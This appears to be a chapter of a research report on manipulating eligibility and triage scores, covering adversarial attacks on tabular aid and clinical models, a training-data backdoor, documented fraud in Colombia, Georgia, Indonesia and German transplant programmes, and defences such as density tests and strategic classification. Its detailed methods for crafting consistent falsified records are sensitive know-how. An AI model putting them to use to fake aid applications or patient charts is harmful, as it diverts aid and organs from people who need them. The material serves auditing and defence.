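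An invented proxy means test shows how the rules work. It predicts daily consumption per person as $1.57, minus 3 cents for each household member, minus 40 cents times the share of members who are children. Households with predicted consumption below $1.25 qualify for aid. The table shows one household's honest record and four altered versions.

| Version | Members | Adults | Children | Share of children | Prediction | Do the fields agree? |
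|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest record | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.40 | $1.26 | yes |
| Share raised slightly | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.45 | $1.24 | no |
| Child added, total unchanged | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.60 | $1.18 | no |
| Child added, total updated | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | $1.19 | yes |
| Adult recorded as a child | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.60 | $1.18 | yes |

Raising the share of children by 0.05 is numerically the smallest of these changes and would bring the household under the threshold, but the record fails because no household of five can be 45% children. The third version fails because three adults and three children make six people. The last two versions pass because the rules test only whether a record could be true, and both would qualify the household for aid. However, the lie is now larger and more concrete, since a visitor to the home could ask to see the third child.

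Models often rely on derived features, such as the share of children in a household, which software would calculate from an applicant's other answers. An applicant controls the answers but may not know what the software derives from them. Changing one answer can also shift several derived features at once, some in ways that don't help the applicant. Novissi's phone model was an extreme case, because subscribers never saw the features that the researchers computed from their calls.

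### The Constrained Adaptive Attack

The method that Simonetto and colleagues propose has two stages. The first adapts projected gradient descent to tables. It turns each rule into a penalty, which is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows as the record departs from it. For the rule that members equal adults plus children, the penalty could be the difference between the two sides. The attack then tries to increase

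*L*(*x*′, *y*) − (sum of the penalties),

which rewards a wrong output and a consistent record at the same time. After each step, a repair operation recalculates any field that an equation defines, such as the household total. The step size starts large and halves whenever progress stalls. The search runs once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, in case the original lies in a region where every uphill path breaks a rule.

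The second stage is an evolutionary search, which runs only on records where the first stage failed to change the model's output. It starts each of 100 generations with 200 altered versions of the record, then combines and mutates them to produce 100 more. It keeps the versions that come closest to the wrong output, change the record least and break the fewest rules. This stage is slower, but it needs only the model's output scores, so it also works on decision trees.

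Simonetto and colleagues attacked five kinds of neural network for tabular data on four datasets. They altered only cases from the class that an attacker would want to disguise: phishing addresses, loans that borrowers failed to repay, network traffic from hijacked computers, and intensive-care patients who died. In the intensive-care data, a successful attack makes the model predict that a patient who died would survive, an error that could lead to under-triage. Accuracy in the table is the share of these altered cases that the models identified correctly, and each range runs from the lowest of the five networks to the highest.

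| Data | Features | Relationship rules | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 63 | 14 | 92.5–94.4% | 8.9–58.0% |
| Loans | 28 | 10 | 66.4–69.5% | 0.0–53.6% |
| Network traffic | 756 | 360 | 95.1–97.8% | 0.0–95.3% |
| Intensive care | 186 | 30 | 72.3–79.7% | 5.3–63.8% |

The results depend heavily on the model, and also on the attack. In the intensive-care data, the attack reversed 18% of the most robust network's correct predictions of death and 93% of the weakest network's. An earlier gradient method that used penalties without adaptive steps lowered the weakest network's accuracy only from 79.7% to 76.0%, while the new gradient stage alone lowered it to 10.2%.

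The results on the network-traffic data, which has 360 rules, show that a network can appear robust because the attack was given too little computation. The gradient stage flipped no predictions. The evolutionary search cut one network's accuracy to zero and another's to 41%, but left the other three above 90%. When the researchers allowed ten times as many generations, two more networks fell to zero, while the remaining two still resisted.

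The attack budget was a total distance of 0.5. If each field runs from 0 to 1, that allows one field to move by half its range or 25 fields to move by a tenth each, so the changes were not always tiny. Halving the budget noticeably reduced the damage, leaving the five intensive-care models with between 29% and 70% accuracy.

Hospitals often use tree ensembles for data like these. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ran the same attack on two such models in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*. On the intensive-care data, boosted trees fell from 80.4% to 35.7% and a random forest from 49.3% to 11.0%. Four of the five neural networks held up better. The study also tested two tabular foundation models, which learn from large numbers of artificial tables and can then handle a new task with only a set of labelled examples. Both fell from above 70% to about 31%.

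Djilani and colleagues also tested attackers who could not see the target model. Records altered to fool one of the foundation models lowered the boosted trees' score from 80.4% to 56.7%, even though the attack had never used the trees. When the attacker's surrogate model and the target were the same type of foundation model, the attack worked about as well with examples of other patients from the same population as with the target's own examples. The Constrained Adaptive Attack has since become a standard test, and *TabularBench* (2024) uses it to compare more than 200 models.

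These datasets only partly resemble those used in triage and aid. The loan data are like a proxy means test in one important way, since in both an applicant with money at stake supplies some fields and the institution controls others. Simonetto and colleagues treated 19 features under the lender's control as immutable. But the borrowers were customers of an American lending company, with documented debts and income, and few informal workers in Togo have such records. The phishing and network data are less similar. A criminal controls the whole website and can rewrite it and try again after every failure, whereas a patient arrives once. The intensive-care data are the closest to triage, and Simonetto and colleagues mention triage as a possible use of such predictions. But a triage nurse works with a handful of observations rather than 186 features, and assigns an urgency level rather than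 predicting death.

### CaFA: learning the rules from the data

Simonetto and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, using knowledge of each domain. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) learns its rules from the data instead, and attacks neural networks in three steps.

First, a program searches the training data for *denial constraints*, rules that certain combinations of values never occur across a pair of records. It allows exceptions in up to 1% of pairs, because real databases contain mistakes. The researchers keep the 5,000 rules that rank best on measures such as brevity and support in the data.

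Second, a version of projected gradient descent alters the record. It scales each step to the range of the field, rounds whole numbers and switches a category only when the accumulated gradient favours another one. No numerical field may change by more than one-thirtieth of its range, which would be 6 beats a minute for a heart-rate field running from 30 to 210. The attack then freezes the field that contributes least and runs again, repeating this to change as few fields as possible.

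Third, a logic solver searches for nearby values that satisfy all the learned rules. It lets only as many fields change as necessary, so the repair is less likely to undo the attack.

The second step accounts for the attacker's effort, which Ben-Tov and colleagues approximate by the number of altered fields and the size of the largest change, since both can be calculated for any table. This measure is crude, because it treats hiding a motorcycle and selling it as the same change. An aid agency would have to supply its own realistic estimates of effort.

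The next table gives results for a standard neural network. Plain projected gradient descent always made the network give a wrong output, but the records it generated almost always broke the learned rules.

| Data | Fields | Plain attack: wrong output | Plain attack: wrong output and rules obeyed | CaFA: wrong output and rules obeyed | Average fields changed by CaFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 10 | 100% | 0.3% | 58.5% | 3.1 |
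| Bank customers | 11 | 100% | 4.9% | 27.3% | 4.1 |
| Census records | 13 | 100% | 3.5% | 32.4% | 3.2 |

The drop from 100% to a few per cent is the clearest evidence that an attack designed for images is a poor test of models that use tabular data. CaFA's lower rates are more informative, though they may include some records that the network had already misclassified, since it got 14% of the census records wrong before any attack.

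Of the data here, the census data are the closest to a household register. They describe people by facts such as education, occupation and marital status, and the model predicts whether each person's income is above a set level. The 32.4% success rate counts errors in both directions, but an applicant for aid gains only by looking poorer. The success rate for that direction alone could be higher or lower.

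Learned rules can also reject records that are unusual but possible, which would matter in aid. For example, a rule that earlier researchers identified in the bank data requires a student to be single and no older than 35. This is true of 99.8% of the records, but a student can be married and 40. The rules that the program learned from the bank data caught 75% of deliberately corrupted records but wrongly rejected 12% of genuine ones. Its rules for the census data rejected 15% of genuine records. An agency that used such rules to screen applications would flag many honest households with unusual circumstances, such as those headed by a child.

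Ben-Tov and colleagues then tried the attack on 11 real phishing pages from a public archive. The dataset came without the software that had turned pages into features, so they wrote their own. They altered the pages by hand to match CaFA's output and got about 55% of them past their own detector. One page needed a web address one character longer with one digit fewer, plus an email function in a part of the code that never runs, and visitors would have seen no difference.

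In this trial, the learned rules worked no better than changing as few fields as possible. They had missed subtle links, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of hyperlink on a page. A record that differs from a genuine one in two or three fields tends to stay consistent because most of it is still true. The same applies to a triage chart on which somebody alters one vital sign. CaFA has not been practical for large clinical tables because, as Djilani and colleagues point out, its rule-learning step doesn't scale to datasets with many constraints.

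### Attacks on hospital records

In an early study of hospital records, *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) used attacks to find which measurements a model depends on too heavily. They trained a neural network to predict death in hospital from 37,559 intensive-care records in MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital. Each record held 19 vital signs and laboratory values per hour for 48 hours, or 912 entries.

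Their attack minimises

max{*z*(current output) − *z*(wanted output), 0} + *λ* · (sum of the absolute changes),

where *z* is the model's score for an outcome. The first term reaches zero once the prediction flips. The second charges for every change and pushes most of them to exactly zero, so the attack concentrates on a few entries. A larger *λ* leaves fewer but bigger changes. For predictions of survival, the attack flipped more than half of the patients by altering about 3% of the entries, or some 27 of the 912, with no change larger than 15% of a measurement's range. Flipping a prediction of death to survival was harder.

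Sun and colleagues then scored each measurement at each hour by multiplying the largest change the attack made to that value in any patient by the share of patients in whom the attack changed it. Adding up each measurement's scores across the hours gives a ranking of measurements.

| Rank | Survival flipped to death | Score | Death flipped to survival | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sodium | 0.64 | Creatinine | 1.95 |
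| 2 | Carbon dioxide | 0.61 | Sodium | 1.48 |
| 3 | Bicarbonate | 0.57 | Lactate | 0.72 |
| 4 | Glucose | 0.51 | Bicarbonate | 0.56 |
| 5 | Creatinine | 0.46 | pH | 0.54 |

The vital signs triage nurses record mostly ranked in the lower half, with temperature last or next to last. Measurements from recent hours were usually the most sensitive, but breathing rate, oxygen saturation and sodium were more sensitive at earlier times. In individual patients, a falsely high sodium value could push the prediction towards survival at one hour and towards death a few hours later, which looks more like a quirk of the network than an effect of physiology.

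The attack had no consistency rules, and some of its altered records could not occur. Three of the laboratory values obey a chemical equation, in which

pH ≈ 6.1 + log₁₀(bicarbonate ÷ (0.03 × carbon dioxide)).

With bicarbonate at 24 and carbon dioxide at 40, the pH is 7.40. If the attacker raises carbon dioxide to 50 and leaves bicarbonate alone, the pH falls to 7.30, so a chart that still shows 7.40 is inconsistent. The researchers also filled hours without measurements with averages and let the attack change each hour separately, whereas in a real record one blood test may account for many of those entries. The ranking still helps identify the model's weak points, but the 3% figure probably overstates how easily someone could exploit them.

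Later attacks altered diagnoses and prescriptions, which hospitals store as codes that can't be changed slightly the way a number can. *SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) targets models that predict how long a patient will go before developing acute kidney injury, so that a hospital can put the most urgent patients first. The attacker can see the model's predictions but not its inner workings. For each code in a patient's history, the method considers removing it, replacing it with a related code, or adding a related code beside it. Two codes count as related if they share a parent in the official classification and often occur in the same patients. The method ranks these actions by how far they move the prediction and how little they alter the clinical picture, then applies them in order, starting with the highest-ranked. It stops if the similarity between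 the old and new histories, as measured by a neural network, falls below 0.90.

The researchers measured the damage with the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is complete reversal. Across four models and 3,549 patients, the attack reduced the index from 0.62–0.71 to 0.06–0.08, which means the models ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. Altering the records of only the 565 patients who had developed kidney injury, about 16% of the total, reduced one model's index from 0.71 to 0.15.

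Those figures describe a worst case that no single patient or doctor could cause. The attacker has to rewrite hundreds or thousands of histories and chooses the direction of each change by looking up what later happened to the patient. The authors suggest that a real attacker might judge urgency from early clinical impressions, which would be less accurate.

The changes are also probably less subtle than the similarity score implies. In one example, the attack made a patient look more urgent by cutting the predicted time from 6.03 to 4.32, when the true value was 6.86. It made 11 changes to a history of 44 codes, including five additions, yet the similarity was still 0.96. Swapping one sedative for another of the same class might well escape notice, but the diagnosis added most often, in 12.4% of cases, was a heart attack, which a clinician who knew the patient would surely question. The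 study did not ask any clinicians to review the changes.

All of this work concerns evasion. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) instead describes poisoning the training data of a mortality model so that a chosen pattern of missing values later triggers the output the attacker wants.

There appears to be no published attack designed for a model that uses structured records to assign triage levels or to warn of sepsis or sudden deterioration. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) reports the nearest experiment, an attack on models that predict death in intensive care from eight facts a triage nurse would normally have: heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature, two blood-pressure values, age and sex. The attack moved each one by 0.05 standard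 deviations, which for heart rate is about one beat a minute if the standard deviation is 20 beats. The AUROC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, fell by 0.23 for a linear model and by 0.68 for a random forest, which left the forest's ranking worse than chance.

These results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. If the eight features were independent and equally weighted, such a change would move a linear score by only 0.14 standard deviations, and the AUROC should fall by less than 0.1. Correlated features could explain a larger drop, but so could chance, since the test used only 100 patients. The attack also changed age and sex, which a real attacker often cannot do. A third model, trained to resist such attacks, showed no drop in performance, but Eniolade acknowledges that the attack may have been poorly targeted.

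### Small changes and plain lies

An obvious objection to this line of research is that anyone who can edit a record can enter false information without a gradient-based attack. A nurse who wants a patient seen sooner can enter a pulse of 130, and an aid applicant can simply not report owning a motorcycle. The officials and doctors who have falsified scores and records did so without such methods.

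Using optimisation to choose which fields to alter adds nothing for an insider who can change any field and whose entries nobody checks. It also adds little when the triage rule is public and has a few simple cut-offs, as the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) does, because the smallest useful change is then obvious. If a patient is clearly not urgent, small changes won't raise their priority, so a nurse would have to falsify the record on a scale that others may notice.

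Attack methods matter more when someone else looks at the record. Simonetto and colleagues note that staff who check cases by hand can stop an attack, so the altered record has to look ordinary. If a nurse writes down a heart rate of 130 and a monitor shows 97 ten minutes later, a colleague will ask questions. If the nurse had written 101, the difference would pass for normal variation, and even an investigator could not prove intent. The methods also matter more when a person controls only part of a record. An applicant whose age, address and phone history come from other databases has two or three answers left to adjust, and can use a search to find which of them would be enough to change the decision.

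This answer is plausible but largely untested. Researchers usually assume that people won't notice a numerically small change, and Simonetto and colleagues acknowledge that none of the proposed measures of subtlety for tables had been checked against human judgement. SurvAttack adds heart attacks to patient records, which suggests that a change can count as small by such a measure and still be obvious to a person. Testing whether triage nurses or aid officers can tell altered records from genuine ones would be more informative than another increase in the attacks' success rate.

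These methods are also useful when there is no attacker, because if a change within ordinary measurement error can reverse a decision, so can an honest mistake. Sun and colleagues proposed their scores for this purpose, so that clinicians would know which values to check again and how often to repeat an expensive blood test. In the triage formula discussed earlier, recording one fewer breath per minute was enough to reclassify an urgent patient as non-urgent. A hospital that knew this could have a second nurse count the breaths of patients near the threshold.

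Such audits are becoming cheap. In Eniolade's main experiment, AI agents received a clinical model, a dataset and a written description of four security tests, including two evasion attacks, and had to write the code for the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs correctly, at an average cost of less than a dollar each. The same agents could presumably write the code for an attacker, but a hospital has the advantage of already having the model and the data.

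An attack finds the worst combination of errors, which may be very rare in practice. To estimate how often honest mistakes change a decision, an auditor has to add random errors of realistic size to many records and count how many decisions change. The fields that an attack singles out are a good place to start adding these errors. A triage nurse records only four or five observations, so random errors often fail to cancel out.

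## Documented manipulation of eligibility and priority scores

Most field evidence on how and why people manipulate scores comes from simple formulas that do not use machine learning. The best-documented cases are in anti-poverty programmes and organ transplantation, where researchers and auditors could compare the recorded data with records the manipulators did not control, such as an independent survey, shop sales or a patient's original chart.

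### Colombia: a jump at 47

In the 1990s Colombia introduced a proxy means test called Sisbén, mainly to decide who could get subsidised health insurance. Interviewers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods, asking about housing, utilities, education, family members and income. A computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families scoring 47 or less qualified. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed its own data.

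In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003. In the first four years, the distribution of scores was smooth around 47. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 on, many more families scored just below 47 than just above it. The table gives the estimated size of the jump at 47 for each year's interviews.

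| 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 1.21 | 1.42 | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.55 |

The estimates appear to be in percentage points of the year's interviews per point of score. For scale, if scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, each point would hold about 1% of families. The first four estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

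Camacho and Conover checked several innocent explanations for the jump at 47. The formula allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, but the number of combinations that produce each score does not jump at 47. A recession in 1999 made many Colombians poorer, but the researchers found no jump when they applied the formula to a 2003 national household survey. Interviewers also did not shift towards poorer neighbourhoods over time in a way that could explain the jump.

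### Detecting bunching with a density test

The statistical check behind these figures is a density test, which the economist Justin McCrary put into a general form in 2008. It relies on the fact that poverty varies gradually across a population. Nothing about real living conditions should make a score of 46.9 much more common than 47.1, so a sudden drop at exactly the eligibility threshold suggests that somebody has been sorting cases. The test has four steps:

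1. Divide the scores into narrow bands and calculate the share of cases in each.
2. Fit a line through the bands just below the threshold and another through those just above, because the true distribution may slope.
3. Extend both lines to the threshold and measure the gap between them.
4. Divide the gap by its standard error. A large result means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

Suppose 4,000 families score within half a point below a threshold and 3,000 within half a point above it. If true scores were spread evenly across that range, each of the 7,000 families would be equally likely to fall on either side. The expected number below the threshold would be 3,500, with a standard deviation of about 42. The actual 4,000 is about 12 standard deviations above that.

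The gap does not show how many scores were changed. Moving 500 families from just above the threshold to just below it would produce the same gap as moving 1,000 families there from much higher up. The test also cannot identify which of the 4,000 families have false scores, and it misses false scores far from the threshold.

In Colombia, Camacho and Conover found one municipality that had recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a poverty score of 31. These people lived in different neighbourhoods, but their records had identical answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker. Across the country, about 415,000 people had answers that were suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% scored below 47, the eligibility cutoff for many social programs, compared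 with about half of respondents in a 1993 national survey.

The researchers also recalculated every score from the recorded answers. Most matched, so the cheats had usually changed the answers and let the official program work out a lower score. In four municipalities, though, a few had carelessly entered whole-number scores that the formula could not produce.

### Elections and the cost of cheating

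Families also had reasons to cheat, and Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding possessions and even borrowing children. But a household was unlikely to have coordinated the same answers among thousands of strangers, which suggests that local officials were involved. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party's next candidate or run again later.

In the early years, many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify. Politicians could therefore win support just by sending out interviewers, and the number of interviews rose around mayoral elections. Camacho and Conover model the choice between this tactic and lowering scores. A politician who weighs votes against costs chooses

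*m* = *K*(1 − *F*)/*c* and *n* = *KF*/*η*,

where *m* is the share of ineligible families whose scores the politician lowers, *n* is the share of interviews held before the election, and *F* is the share of families already below the threshold. *K* rises with the value of winning and the closeness of the race. The costs of the two tactics are *c* for lowering scores and *η* for timing interviews. Once officials had the formula, *c* fell, so the model predicts more cheating.

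It also predicts more cheating in close races. In the six months before an election, the jump was 0.18 standard deviations larger, or roughly 15% of the average jump, in a municipality whose previous race had been about 18 percentage points closer. This estimate uses only 132 observations. The researchers found no significant link in the same months one year earlier, but that estimate, 0.07, is too imprecise to rule out a similar effect. The timing of the jump is much stronger evidence than its link to elections.

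Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had altered scores, equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified. The cost was about 7% of the health and social security budget. Because eligibility depended on a fixed threshold of 47 rather than a ranking, the loss fell on the budget, which could have paid for other help for poor people. Some of the three million may have needed the help anyway, since the formula makes mistakes.

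### Georgia: asking for a second assessment

In Georgia, households themselves appear to have manipulated their scores. The country's Targeted Social Assistance programme pays cash to poor families according to a proxy means test, and the payment falls in steps as the score rises. The largest drop comes at a score of 65,000, where a family of four loses about 120 lari a month. Average household income near that threshold was 288 lari, or about $100. A household that thinks its score is wrong can request a new interview after a year.

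*Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2024) compares families' first and last scores between 2015 and 2019. The distribution of first scores was smooth across the 65,000 threshold, but last scores bunched just below it. The share of households that had requested a new interview was about 10% just below the threshold and 30% just above it. Agency-initiated interviews showed no such jump.

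The paper models the decision as a gamble. A household requests a new interview if

*p*(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of a lower score, *q* the chance that the agency detects false information, *G* the gain from a higher payment, *L* the loss from a sanction and *C* the trouble of going through another interview. The sanction is severe, because the agency suspends all benefits for at least a year. About 45% of requests led to a higher payment and no sanction.

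The researchers compared these interviews with those the agency initiated. Households that had asked for a new interview were more likely to have stopped reporting livestock. Land, buildings and the quality of the home, which are harder to hide or move, did not change in the same way. The households most likely to respond to the threshold were rural and somewhat poorer than others with similar scores.

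The bunching could have arisen even if every family was honest. A proxy means test measures poverty with error, and a family just above the threshold has far more reason to request a second measurement than one just below. Suppose 10% of families just below and 30% of those just above request one, tell the truth, and receive new scores scattered at random around the old ones. The new scores spread smoothly across the threshold, but 90% of the old scores just below it remain, compared with only 70% of those just above. The final distribution therefore has a jump at the threshold. Nearly half of the remeasured families very close to the threshold would also get a better score by chance, which is not far from the observed success rate.

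The missing livestock are better evidence of manipulation, but the data cannot show whether a family hid its animals or sold them. A family that had lost its animals would also have good reason to request a new interview. McConnell and Millán-Quijano estimate that manipulation cost 109,000 lari a month, a quarter of what the programme initially paid to households scoring between 65,000 and 70,000. They call this a conservative lower bound, but they count every successful request as manipulation, so the true figure could be lower.

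### Indonesia: one more question about televisions

*The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, by Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), reports an experiment on whether people give up possessions to look poorer. Every few years, Indonesia sends interviewers to people's homes to decide who should receive aid. In 2015 this census covered 25 million households. The researchers worked with the government to randomly assign each of the country's 34 provinces a question about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms, and another about either mobile-phone SIM cards or toilets.

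About six months later, a separate national survey asked all respondents all four questions. In provinces where the census had included the television question, 16% fewer households (1.7 percentage points) reported owning a flat-screen television. People may have feared that the survey was connected to aid, though it was not. The difference had disappeared a year later. The other three questions had no detectable effect on what people reported.

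Shops in the same provinces sold as many televisions as before. For ownership to fall by 16% within six months, sales would have had to fall by 62%, and the sales data rule out a fall of more than about 6%. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that at least 94% of the drop in reported ownership came from what people told interviewers. People could easily have hidden a television under a cloth, and doing so was a good guess at how to qualify. The researchers estimated that denying ownership could raise a household's chance of qualifying by up to 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items.

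### Why the results differ

| | Colombia | Georgia | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Mainly local officials | Households | Households |
| What they knew | The whole formula | Their own result and, apparently, the threshold | Which possessions the census covered |
| What changed | Recorded answers | Livestock, hidden or sold | Answers about televisions |
| Main evidence | Jump at 47 and repeated answers | Jump at 65,000 after new interviews | Fewer reported televisions, unchanged sales |

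Colombian officials could work out in advance which answers would produce a qualifying score and enter them with almost no effort. Georgian households had less information, but they learned their result and could try again. Those who scored just above 65,000 knew that a slightly lower score might be worth 120 lari a month. Indonesian families were asked about 34 kinds of housing feature and possession, and a secret formula scored their answers. They could falsely deny owning a television without losing anything, whereas getting rid of it meant a certain loss for an uncertain gain.

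The studies also measured different things. The Georgian researchers focused on households near a threshold, while the Indonesian sales figures covered all buyers, most of whom were probably nowhere near qualifying for aid. Unchanged sales therefore do not rule out that a small group close to the threshold gave up purchases. The 16% drop also does not measure lying in the aid census itself. That census included the television question in only some provinces, so the researchers had no comparison group for the answers.

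Secrecy probably helped in Indonesia, but it is not enough to prevent manipulation. Colombia introduced a new questionnaire and a secret formula in 2003, and Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Martha Bottia and colleagues that documented manipulation by individuals under the new system. A field experiment in Kenya, described in the next section, directly tested how people respond to a decision rule.

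### Germany: false dialysis reports

Donor livers in Germany go to patients through Eurotransplant, a non-profit organisation that allocates organs in several European countries. The main measure of urgency is the MELD score, which estimates a patient's risk of dying within three months without a transplant. The standard formula is

MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43,

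where bilirubin reflects liver function, INR measures how slowly the blood clots and creatinine reflects kidney function. Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so the rules set it at the maximum of 4.0 for any patient on dialysis.

Under this rule, falsely reporting dialysis could raise a patient's score substantially. *Regelverstöße in der Transplantationsmedizin* (Otto, 2013), a transplant surgeon's presentation on rule violations, gives the example of a patient with bilirubin of 8.5, an INR of 1.8 and creatinine of 1.2, whose score rises from 23 to 34 when dialysis is falsely reported. The Sächsische Landesärztekammer, Saxony's medical association, noted that patients with middling scores gained most from false data. Those whose creatinine was already at the maximum would have gained nothing from a dialysis report.

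An anonymous caller exposed the practice at the university hospital in Göttingen, and the case became public in the summer of 2012. Inspectors then examined every liver-transplant programme in the country. *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers*, a summary by the German Reference Centre for Ethics in the Life Sciences (DRZE), reports evidence of systematic and deliberate false statements at four of the 24 programmes: Göttingen, Leipzig, Munich's rechts der Isar hospital and Münster. Besides reporting dialysis that never took place, doctors had misreported laboratory values and the number and size of tumours. Otto also lists tampering with blood samples, for example by adding urine or substituting another patient's blood.

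Accounts differ on how much of this was falsification. Rehsmann (2023), in *A revealing scandal*, writes that 75% of the cases investigated at Göttingen involved falsified records. Otto's table shows the same proportion, 79 of 105 patients, but for rule violations of all kinds. Some of these were transplants to patients who had not abstained from alcohol for six months, which a doctor could carry out without falsifying anything. Across all the centres, Otto counts violations in 296 of 1,182 patients checked, 219 of them at the four centres with systematic manipulation.

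Later audits found similar practices with other organs. *Manipulationen in der Transplantationsmedizin* (Verrel, 2020) summarises audits of 2,153 liver, heart and lung transplants, most performed before the scandal broke. Auditors found systematic violations in 14 of 61 programmes and in nearly 19% of the transplants. Heart programmes misreported the drugs that patients were receiving, while lung programmes misreported oxygen needs or tested venous blood, which contains less oxygen than the arterial blood the test requires. At one heart centre, the timing of on-and-off drug doses exactly matched the deadlines for renewing a patient's high-urgency status, though the centre defended the treatment as modern medicine.

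Zeier (2021), in *The Silence of Organizations*, blames the manipulation on the shortage of organs, competition between centres and a hierarchy in which staff followed the head of department over the official rules. A transplant surgeon told Rehsmann that colleagues always asked how many operations a centre had done and never how many patients had survived. Many of the doctors were probably trying to save their own patients at the expense of patients elsewhere. Money does not seem to have been the main motive, and Verrel reports no sign that privately insured patients received preference.

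Prosecutors charged the Göttingen surgeon with eleven counts of attempted manslaughter, on the grounds that other patients might have died for lack of an organ, and three counts of causing death through bodily harm. A state court acquitted the surgeon in 2015, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal in 2017. According to Rehsmann, falsifying the data had not been a crime at the time, and no one could establish whether anyone had died as a result.

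Germany has since made such falsification a criminal offence. Hospitals set up transplant conferences with doctors from several disciplines, and the authorities opened a confidential office for reporting concerns. Auditors now visit every programme in a three-year cycle, whether or not they suspect wrongdoing, and compare the data sent to Eurotransplant with the original treatment records. Zeier adds that treating doctors can no longer access the Eurotransplant database, and that in most centres only transplant coordinators enter the data.

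The scandal may also have reduced organ donation. DRZE reports 459 deceased donors in the first half of 2013, compared with between 548 and 667 in the same period of earlier years. Observers attribute the fall to the loss of trust.

### Computed attacks on live systems

None of these studies reports the use of a computed adversarial perturbation against a live emergency or humanitarian system. But none was designed to find one, and the scores they examined were simple enough to manipulate without one. As of 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues knew of no such attack in health care, and whether one has happened since is an open question. Fabricated disaster images do not answer it, because inventing a scene is different from computing a small change to a real input.

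The German case shows why a lack of reports is weak evidence that manipulation is absent. Until 2012, auditors checked only individual cases that had already aroused suspicion. Zeier recalls rumours of manipulation at the German transplant society's annual meetings in the year or two before the scandal, but an investigation began only after an anonymous call.

If each attack independently has a probability *d* of becoming public, the chance that none of *N* attacks becomes public is (1 − *d*)ᴺ. With *d* at 1%, that chance is 61% for 50 attacks and 5% for 300. The absence of public reports is therefore stronger evidence against hundreds of attacks than against dozens, but it is weak evidence against either if *d* is much lower than 1%. The probability could easily be lower for a perturbation small enough to pass for measurement error.

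A system's own data can reveal more than public reports. Thousands of small manipulations around a fixed threshold would leave a jump in the distribution of scores, even if every altered record looked normal. A density test could find that jump whether the score came from a formula or a neural network. The test would probably miss a handful of altered records, and it works poorly when places go to the highest-ranked applicants, because the threshold changes each round. Finding those cases requires an original record to compare with the data that reached the model, as the German auditors had.

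## Decision rules trained to expect manipulation

A density test can reveal manipulation only after it has happened. An institution can instead predict how people will respond to a decision rule before adopting it, and choose the rule that will be most accurate once they have responded. Computer scientists call this *strategic classification*. It deals with strategic manipulation, in which people alter their own behaviour or answers to get a better decision.

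### Committing to a rule first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its standard form. Its opening example is a school that learns that pupils do better when their parents own many books. If the school selected pupils by the number of books their parents own, parents could buy books without reading them.

The paper treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits before the other responds. The institution first commits to a published rule that accepts or rejects each person. Each person then changes their features from *x* to *x*′ only if the benefit of acceptance is greater than the cost of the change, *c*(*x*, *x*′). The institution wants its decisions to be correct for people's original features.

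Suppose an aid programme wants to reach every family whose true poverty score is below 50, with lower scores meaning greater poverty. Any family can take up to 5 points off its score for less than the aid is worth. With a threshold of 50, families with true scores of up to 55 would qualify. If the programme lowers the threshold to 45, families below 50 can still qualify and families above 50 can't, so every decision is correct. However, families between 45 and 50 have to manipulate their scores to get aid meant for them.

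Hardt and colleagues proved that finding a good rule is easy for some kinds of cost and hard for others. The easy kind, which they call separable, has the form

*c*(*x*, *x*′) = max{0, *c*₂(*x*′) − *c*₁(*x*)}.

Here the cost of changing position is the price of the new position, *c*₂, minus the value of the old one, *c*₁. For example, a family that has 50 books and wants 100 only has to buy 50 more. If acceptance is worth *B*, a person at position *x* can get in whenever *c*₁(*x*) is greater than the lowest *c*₂ among accepted positions, minus *B*. Once people respond to the published rule, however complicated it is, it works as a cut-off on *c*₁. The institution only has to find the best cut-off, and Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that comes as close as desired to the lowest possible error.

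When the cost of manipulation can take any form, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that there is also no fast method for finding a local optimum, a rule that no small adjustment would improve, unless P and PLS, two classes of problem that researchers believe to be different, are the same. These are worst-case results, and they don't rule out finding a good rule when an agency uses only a handful of features.

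### A linear rule with measured costs

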